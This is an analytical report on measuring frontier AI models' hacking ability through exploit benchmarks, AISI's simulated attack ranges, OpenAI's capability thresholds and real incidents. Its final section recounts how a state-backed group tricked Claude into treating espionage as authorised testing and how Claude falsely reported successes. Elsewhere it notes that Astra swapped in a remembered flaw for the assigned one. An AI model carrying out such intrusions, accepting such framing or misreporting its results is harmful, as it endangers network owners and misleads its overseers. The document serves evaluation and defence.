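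Software makers could also check each zero-day that attackers use against their own unpublished findings. If they had already found most of these flaws, fixing them sooner would have prevented the attacks. If they had found very few, defenders and attackers would be finding different flaws, and even fixing a huge number of flaws might do little to stop zero-day attacks.

Breach statistics would be more useful if they separated systems that update automatically, systems that people update by hand and devices that no longer receive fixes. If Schneier is right, break-ins through software flaws should fall first among systems that update automatically, and attackers should concentrate on the devices that no longer receive fixes.

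## Test results by skill, and whether quickly checked skills improve faster

If hacking is an early AI skill because a machine can check success, models' test scores should rise faster for building exploits than for staying unnoticed. This prediction is hard to test because researchers can't run thousands of attempts at a task without an automatic way to score them. Most available scores therefore come from the skills predicted to improve first.

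### Three tests built from real flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets the flawed code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. A checking program then runs that input on the software from before and after the fix. The attempt succeeds if only the old version crashes, which is good evidence that the agent triggered the intended flaw and not another. The test covers only memory errors.

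Crashing a program is still far from controlling it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures progress from one to the other with 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It uses the same 16-step ladder that Brumley's group uses for training. The agent receives both the flaw and its fix, so it hardly has to search for the faulty lines. For the higher steps, the grader sets a new random challenge each time, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. For example, the grader might put a random number in a part of memory that the exploit should not be able to reach, and require the agent to return it.

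*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. It proves that the exploit works by retrieving a hidden string. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit. The headline scores are for targets with the standard protections switched off. Success rates fall substantially, though not to zero, when the protections are on.

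| Benchmark | What the agent must achieve | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A crash caused by the described flaw | 22.0% (GPT-5, 2025) | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| ExploitBench | Up to full control of V8, in 16 steps | Full control through 18 of 41 flaws (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 100% of the available credit (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ExploitGym | Running code without permission | 17.5% (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026) |

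Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives the latest CyberGym figure and puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 close behind at 83.8%. The ExploitBench score comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The newest ExploitGym score is also OpenAI's own, published in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

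Models now score nearly as high on CyberGym as the test allows. Epoch AI found that roughly 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify a particular flaw, and that leading models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be crashes caused by the wrong flaw, which are poor evidence of how much skill the models lack. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, longer test built from 920 flaws, in which the agent has to find, trigger and repair each flaw.

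Models have more room to improve on ExploitGym, but less than GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% suggests. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code. If the highest possible score is 65%, GPT-6 Cyber has already reached about three quarters of it. This estimate is rough because OpenAI uses a revised version of the benchmark with 869 flaws.

### A perfect score on old flaws

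ExploitBench went from hard to saturated in four months. In May, Lee and Brumley gave nine models three tries at each flaw. The eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code and often made V8 crash. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, gained full control, through a single flaw and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, gained full control through 18 flaws. (Brumley's figure of 30, quoted earlier, is higher than the one in this paper.) In September, GPT-6 Astra received full credit for all 41 flaws, although OpenAI gave it five tries at each instead of three.

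Some of that score probably comes from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to gain control. All 41 flaws were public, so the training data could easily have included accounts of them.

OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI says that a cap on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit the cap less often.

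The drop from 100% to 39.0% overstates how much Astra relied on memory, because the new test is harder in other ways. It requires exploits that work in official releases of Chrome, and some of the 20 flaws may not give an attacker control under its rules. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more informative. Neither model could have read about these flaws in training, and Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol, even on Sol's better figure. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.

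Another fresh test measured reverse engineering, or working out how a program behaves without its source code. Attackers of commercial products often have to do this. Astra fully solved 88.0% of 262 programs compiled from privately written code on the first try, compared with 55.9% for Sol.

### What a captured flag leaves out

OpenAI has stopped using its internal capture-the-flag tasks to assess its most capable models, because those models now solve nearly all of the tasks. A model that solves them all has clearly learned a lot about hacking, but the tasks leave out several difficulties that an attacker faces.

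A CTF player knows that the program has a flaw and that someone has found a way to exploit it. If the packaging company's gateway were a CTF challenge, the agent would not have to decide whether to spend another day on it or try the spare-parts website instead. The program in a CTF is also often small, the player can stop after finding a hidden string, and nobody is watching for failed attempts.

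Irregular is a security company that evaluates AI models for their developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test suite, FrontierCyber, that restores some of the uncertainty because nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route in advance. The agent gets real, current software or hardware and a goal that a machine can verify. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
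|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty don't match the models' results. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and in a browser's JavaScript component, though the browser's sandbox was switched off. The suite still doesn't include defenders who respond to attacks.

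### Whether hacking is early compared with programming

Researchers combine such results into a trend in two main ways. Epoch AI's cyber index merges about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. The index rose along a fairly straight line from early 2025. Mythos Preview achieved the score that this line would have reached about seven months later (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't firmly establish that Mythos Preview was further ahead.

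The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a time horizon instead. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

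In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which means the horizon would grow about 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. When AISI published these results in May, it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

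Horizons are hard to measure partly because the test has too few long tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 50. AISI also deliberately keeps the token budget low, because without the limit the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon at all.

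AI models' time horizons have grown at practically the same rate in programming as in hacking. Using data from METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculates that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate of the doubling time for hacking ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which single model is left out.

These trends therefore don't show hacking improving faster than programming. That fits the argument that quickly checked skills improve faster, since both kinds of task usually end with an automatic check. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that much of hacking is programming. To show that hacking is an early AI capability because success is easy to check, researchers would need to compare it with skills where the check is slow or unreliable.

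### Exploitation improved and evasion did not

Irregular's results include one such comparison. It gave both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra its Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 short tasks in three areas.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Between these two models, exploitation improved to the maximum the test could measure, while evasion did not improve. This fits the argument that quickly checked skills improve faster, because an intruder gets very little feedback on staying unnoticed.

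The small number of tasks, only 22 across three areas, weakens this result. Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It averaged 100% in the two areas other than evasion, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If there were only four evasion tasks, a model that always solved two and never solved the other two would score 50%. The flat average could then be due to two unusually hard tasks, which would make it very weak evidence about evasion in general.

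Irregular scored the evasion tasks, so they must also have had some way of deciding whether a model passed. A developer could use a similar check in training, for instance by rewarding the model when a security product raises no alert. The evasion score may have stayed flat because OpenAI did little training of this kind or deliberately discouraged such behaviour. In either case, the score would reflect OpenAI's choices rather than how hard evasion is to learn.

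Other scores from the same evaluation are evidence against the idea that quickly checked skills improve faster. CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's suites, consists of ten long attack scenarios in which the agent has to plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. These skills are much harder to check than an exploit. Yet the average score rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, a bigger gain in percentage points than in any of the three short-task areas.

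Better exploitation could explain part of that gain. If a scenario had ten independent steps, raising the success rate at each step from 88% to 95% would raise the overall rate from about 27% to 59%. Sol had also already reached 94% on the short network tasks, so the scenarios may have been the only one of the two suites with much room for improvement.

The comparison between exploitation and evasion is limited evidence for the argument, because it involves two models from one developer and one of its two scores is already at the maximum. A more convincing test would use dozens of evasion tasks, ranging from easy to hard, and several generations of models from different companies.

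### Security training or better coding

It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from security training and how much from better general programming. The answer affects what AI companies can do about it, because they can leave hacking exercises out of training but are unlikely to stop improving their models at programming.

Some early evidence suggested that coding skill carries over poorly to hacking. In the 2025 CyberGym tests, models that researchers had specially trained to fix software bugs scored 2.0% or less, while Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, scored 17.9%. Wang and colleagues attributed the gap to the difference between the tasks, since fixing a bug often takes a small local change, while triggering a flaw means tracing an input from the program's entry point to the faulty line. But the specially trained models were tuned for one type of coding test, so their scores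 don't show whether a leading model gets better at hacking as it gets better at programming in general.

The same tests suggest that general reasoning helps. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. Its security training was the same in both cases, so the extra 14 points came from reasoning for longer. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained only slightly from reasoning.

OpenAI has released versions of several models for security work, which allows another comparison. Its November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a version of Astra trained to find and validate vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. The scores below are for ExploitGym.

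| General model | Score | Security version | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | About 14 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | About 2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | About 6 points |

GPT-5.5-Cyber did better than its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, probably because OpenAI ran them under different conditions. The revised ExploitGym keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing extra software, partly to prevent cheating. Conditions affect scores a lot in this test. For example, GPT-5.5 solved only 13% of the flaws when the benchmark's creators gave it two hours for each. The differences in the table are therefore rough, and some of the gap may come from security versions refusing fewer requests. But Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks even when Astra didn't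 refuse.

OpenAI tested Sol and Astra, both general models, under the same conditions, and Astra scored 12 points higher. That is about twice the gain from Astra to its security version, so general improvement seems to have contributed more than the last stage of specialised training.

That doesn't settle the cause, because a general model's training may include hacking exercises too. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, and the system card describes Astra's training only in general terms. Astra also improved at ordinary coding, gaining 21 points over Sol on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 coding benchmark but only one point on DeepSWE. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether the coding gains caused the hacking gains or happened at the same time.

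Anthropic's account of Mythos, which reportedly had no training on security tasks, is the best evidence that a model can get most of its hacking ability from general skill. OpenAI's security versions suggest that training on security tasks improves that ability further. A developer could measure the two effects separately by training one copy of a model on hacking tasks and another for just as long on ordinary programming, then testing both on flaws disclosed after the training.

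### OpenAI's thresholds in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, gives another way to ask whether hacking is early, because it sets capability levels in several dangerous fields. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help.
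- It can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI applied the lower level, High, to biology before cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that its models were approaching High in biology in June 2025. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In each field, OpenAI made the first High designation as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

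Cybersecurity then overtook biology in OpenAI's assessments. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and by the model's release in September it had concluded that Astra had. Astra did not reach OpenAI's provisional markers for the Critical level in biology.

The evidence for the cyber designation includes tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra, which could run up to 64 helper agents, broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its exploit to that release. Astra also gained higher permissions on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

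Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, because the targets, computing budgets and definitions of "hardened" may have differed. OpenAI hasn't named the products while their makers repair the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check how well protected the products were.

The biology tests mostly ask the model to predict laboratory measurements, such as how a change to a protein affects what it does. Astra did no better than Sol on two of the three tests with published scores for both models. On the third, Astra scored 0.40 and Sol scored 0.30, against a marker of 0.60. A version of Astra that doesn't refuse dangerous requests also fell short of the markers, so refusals don't explain the result.

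Slow feedback is one plausible explanation for the difference, since a laboratory may need weeks to find out whether a prediction about a protein is right. But OpenAI also chose the thresholds, and different ones could have changed the order even if the models' skills were the same. In biology, the High threshold is about helping a novice with a known pathogen, and the Critical threshold is about helping an expert with a new one. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold is about what a model can do alone.

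## Test results on whole attacks in simulated networks

OpenAI's second condition for the Critical level is about complete attacks. A model can be good at the separate skills an attack requires without being able to complete one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's hardest capture-the-flag tasks. In the same evaluation, it took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts.

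AISI has published results on three cyber ranges. It planted an attack route in the first two but not in the third, which it expected no model released in 2026 to complete.

### AISI's three ranges

The Last Ones is a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could break in from outside.

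Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs physical machinery. It has seven steps, according to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog. Zero Energy, the newest range, simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research.

A program can check success on all of these tests. On The Last Ones, it counts how many of the 32 milestones the agent has reached, so AISI can report average progress as well as the share of attacks completed. On Zero Energy, the agent has to recover the scrambled password of a particular administrator account, and the grader simply compares the answer with the real password.

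| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated target | Company network | Industrial control system | Windows network of a research firm |
| Route | Planted, 32 steps | Planted, 7 steps | None planted |
| Defences | Weak, with nobody watching | Weak, with nobody watching | Strict settings and automated protection, with nobody watching |
| First success | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Later version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published December 2026 |

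### Results on the two weakly defended ranges

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished three, according to AISI's May post, though AISI had earlier reported two (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

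Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and from 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the two intervals overlap a lot. If both versions of Mythos really succeeded 45% of the time, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

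The uncertainty grows if someone uses these figures to predict the results of repeated attacks. An agent that can restart freely and has a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If its chance per attempt is 7%, the five-attempt figure is only about 30%, and if it is 65%, the agent almost certainly succeeds.

Average progress is a better measure for comparing models, because each run contributes up to 32 results instead of one. Cooling Tower also supports AISI's view that the newer Mythos was stronger, since the newer version finished three of ten attempts and the April version never finished. The April version got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office technology, so its failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

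AISI concluded in April that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one. Both simulated networks lacked defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

### Letting agents work for longer

The ranges also allow a fairly direct test of the argument about retrying. If agents can tell what works and try again, the same model should get further when it can use more tokens.

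On The Last Ones, the models AISI tested kept completing more steps as their token budgets grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaging about 22 steps at that limit, and AISI expected Mythos to keep improving with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with less than 30 million tokens.

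That threshold applies to each attempt separately. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each use as many tokens in total as one attempt of 100 million, but based on AISI's evidence, none of the ten would have finished. With each restart, the agent loses the passwords it had collected and its map of the network. An intruder who is removed from a real network loses much of this too, so the benefit of a large token budget depends partly on staying in the network long enough to use it.

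McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found something similar outside hacking. They compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped least on programming and mathematics tasks where the agent's changes to its environment persist, and most on tasks where the agent only answers a question.

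Agents on The Last Ones were told when they had finished the whole attack, but not how many steps they had completed. They had to judge their progress from the network's responses, such as whether a login worked. This is closer to a real intruder's situation than some training, which gives the agent credit for each step.

AISI reports that extra computing seems to help most where agents can check their own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. This is consistent with the idea that good feedback makes retrying useful, but the models also had no tools or environment to explore in the medical test, which may be another reason they levelled off.

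AISI has to use its shorter, separate hacking tasks to measure more precisely how success depends on the number of tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

More computing keeps helping, but equal gains require ever larger increases. If each doubling of the token budget adds five points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about 17 points, and gaining another 17 requires a budget of a billion. One likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty, so each larger budget makes another group of them solvable.

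Larger token budgets also help newer models more than older ones. For the leading models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. An evaluator who keeps the budget small and fixed so that results are comparable will therefore underestimate the newest models most.

Beyond some point, spending more on one attempt is wasteful. AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On hard tasks, it fell at first as the budget for each attempt grew, then rose because the extra tokens went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake or were following a hopeless idea. A sensible attacker would stop these runs and start new ones. On a defended network, the attacker may not be able to start over, since long runs also produce more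 failures for someone to notice.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, because the earlier ranges were becoming too easy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, says that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

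The network has separate Windows account systems for the corporate offices, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic. Help Net Security reports that the models started without any login to these systems and received only the objective.

| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
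|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. AISI's testing specialists underestimated the models even though they had seen the spring results.

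The models used cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI called this original research and had not seen it on its earlier ranges. Ptacek's colleague had expected agents to succeed only by recombining published techniques. The models evidently did more than follow a known procedure, though the best human attackers may already have known techniques that were new to AISI's tests.

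Twelve successes in twelve runs give a fairly narrow interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, so they are strong evidence that it can take over that network reliably. They are much weaker evidence about what share of similar networks it could take over, because every run had the same target. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks, it would have a sample of one, and a single success is compatible with a true share anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

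The same applies to the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range. On a single difficult target, a modest improvement can turn constant failure into constant success. Irregular's more varied scenarios showed a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but one far smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%.

### How the conditions affected the result

Switching off the models' cyber safeguards affects who could use the models for an attack, but it doesn't make the attack easier. A criminal using the public version would face refusals and monitoring that AISI's agents did not.

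The absence of a security team, human or AI, matters much more. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15 hours, and half of GPT-6 Astra's took longer than 42. A team that checked its alerts only once a day would probably have had a chance to intervene in many of these runs. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks such attacks would be detectable but warns that this helps only if defenders react in time.

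AISI also misconfigured a router when setting up the network. The models should have had to take over a machine on the network's edge before reaching internal systems, but the error let them reach those systems from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. In Mathur's report, AISI describes this as a position of "assumed compromise". The next version will test starting points both inside and outside the network.

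The router error removes one stage from the attack, so the result can't show that either model would have broken in from outside. But the error doesn't explain why they succeeded at the rest, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same range and failed. The error is also fairly realistic. This small network still contained a serious mistake after SpecterOps and the NCSC had both worked on it and AISI had spent five months on it. The packaging company's one administrator looks after several hundred computers and has probably made a few serious mistakes too.

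AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well inside its simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps some login secrets where most software on the machine can't read them. Intruders often move through Windows networks by collecting such secrets, so Credential Guard could have blocked or slowed some of the models' routes through the network. AISI would have to repeat the test with it on to find out whether the models could manage without those routes. Of the technical limitations, this one and the router error seem the most likely to have changed the result.

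The missing security updates are less of a problem. The machines had only fixes from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind. It therefore wouldn't count as a hardened target under a strict definition. But the patching figures from Verizon and Moody's suggest that many real companies update no faster. The agents also had no internet connection, so they couldn't look up flaws that had become public since their training.

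It is less clear whether the network's simplicity helped or hurt the models. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most companies now use to manage logins. AISI says that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. An agent that can take over Zero Energy might therefore struggle with systems it hasn't been tested on. But Zero Energy also lacks weaknesses that attackers can exploit in real networks, such as employees who can be tricked and forgotten servers that haven't been updated in years.

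There is a little evidence on the effect of network size. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to generate simulated networks automatically, and it tests agents on the same attack route in smaller and larger networks. Agents were moderately less successful in the larger networks and spent much more effort exploring irrelevant machines. A larger version of Zero Energy would probably have taken the models longer, which again matters mainly if someone is monitoring the network.

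Finally, the agent's only goal was to get the administrator's scrambled password, and the run ended once it did. Control of that account would give a spy access to most of the research network, but the spy would still have to find the valuable files and remove them without setting off an alarm.

### AISI's floor and the NCSC's warning

AISI calls its findings a conservative estimate that "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. AISI reasons that the results could improve with better supporting software, a larger budget, or a human who steers the agent when it goes wrong. The models' unfamiliar behaviour also led AISI to think they could do more than it had observed.

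The NCSC warned against overinterpreting the same test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' real networks.

These statements are compatible because AISI's floor applies only to this network, where more effort to draw out the models' abilities could have raised the result but not lowered it. With the router repaired, Credential Guard running and a team on duty, the success rate could be well below 100%, even for an agent with better software and a larger budget.

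Haigh, of the NCSC, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks without human help, given the security practices the agency commonly finds. This seems reasonable, because if the models can defeat a network that specialists spent months securing, they should also be able to take over some ordinary networks that nobody monitors at night. The test doesn't help much in estimating how many.

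He advises organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days. The packaging company, which has left its gateway unpatched for five weeks, would have to patch much faster.

### Astra and fully hardened targets

In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not defeat fully hardened targets. This seems to contradict AISI's result, in which the same model took over Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs.

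This is probably partly because the two organisations tested different kinds of target. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests agents against products such as a database or a phone. To defeat a well-protected product, the agent needs a flaw that the product's makers and everyone else who has searched the code have missed. In a network, the agent can also use mistakes in how the products are set up and in which machines trust each other. A company can make these mistakes even if the products it buys are secure, and larger networks tend to have more such mistakes.

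Zero Energy was also not fully hardened, since it had the older fixes, the missing protection and the router error. Irregular's article doesn't define "fully hardened", but a target with these weaknesses might not have qualified.

The computing budget could be another reason. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days to solve Zero Energy. Irregular doesn't say how long its agents could work. If it stopped them after a few hours, some attempts may have failed only because time ran out.

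The difference matters for OpenAI's Critical rating because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. Irregular's finding casts some doubt on whether Astra meets the first, about zero-days, while AISI's result bears on the second, about complete attacks. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought their findings supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. That is a fair reading of the second condition if Zero Energy counts as hardened, which is debatable because of the router and the disabled protections.

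### An open range from Fudan University

AISI's ranges are private, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or try different conditions. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open alternative with two parts. In the first, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, which they can examine only from outside. In the second, agents start with a foothold and try to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines.

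Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested six combinations of a model and agent software. GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software did best on both parts.

| Part of the attack | With only a starting address | With detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

For the web tasks, agents received hints about which pages had flaws and what kinds. For the network tasks, the hints included the network's layout and its specific vulnerabilities. Agents still failed at more than half of the work, so finding the weak points can't have been their only difficulty. Many lost track partway through a long series of steps, and results varied considerably between runs.

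The low score on web applications is only partly reassuring, because an attacker doesn't need to find every way in. If each vulnerability counts as one task, 16.1% of 110 is about 18 vulnerabilities, or slightly more than one per application on average. They may all be in a few badly written applications, but that would be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs.

Unlike AISI's, some of these ranges defend against the intruder with security software on the machines and honeypots, which are decoys that exist only to reveal an intruder who touches them. The agents sometimes got past the security software, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have used. This fits Irregular's finding that evasion lagged behind exploitation, and it supports the view that a security team would have made Zero Energy considerably harder.

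The Fudan results are for GPT-5.5, which came two releases before GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in only two or three of every ten attempts, so its results at Fudan don't conflict with Astra's success on Zero Energy. The Fudan scores are probably out of date as a measure of the best models.

*RangeFactory* tested four agents on a far more varied set of 1,148 simulated networks, made by placing 287 attack routes in four settings each. The best agent failed on nearly half of the networks, even though it was given the layout, the vulnerabilities and the necessary passwords. But each agent had only one attempt per network, with at most an hour and 300 turns, and a refusal counted as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed Zero Energy every time under a one-hour limit, since its fastest run took more than five hours.

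The benchmark's breadth could make up for the main statistical weakness of AISI's result. Running the Astra models on several hundred networks, with budgets as large as AISI's, would show how often they succeed on targets that nobody chose with them in mind. Adding a security team to a sample of those networks would then give a first estimate of how often the models still succeed when someone is trying to stop them.

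## What attackers and AI agents have done on real networks

Attackers have been using AI agents on real networks since at least September 2025, including some networks that people monitor for intruders. These incidents are harder to interpret than tests because most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products, and it seldom shows how many attempts failed.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

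Anthropic detected the espionage campaign mentioned earlier in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tricked Claude into treating the work as authorised security testing. It also built software that split each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude and kept track of the results.

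People chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude explored the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, built exploits and wrote up what it found. A person then decided whether to break in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy agency. People approved the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

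Anthropic gives two examples of how the work was divided:

| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In these examples, the operator accounts for about 3–5% of the time. Anthropic's estimate for people across the campaign is higher, at 10–20% of total effort, perhaps because it includes work such as choosing targets. Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The split depends heavily on what one counts. Claude might send thousands of requests between two human approvals, so it would account for well over 90% of the actions but a much smaller share of the important decisions.

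Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. It might have got into more if Anthropic had not banned the group's accounts as it found them.

Claude also frequently claimed successes it had not achieved. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A login attempt quickly shows whether a password works, but no automatic check can determine how useful a document is to a spy.

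Outsiders have been unable to verify most of this account because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for traces of the same group. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AI, and its report recommends using AI for defence.

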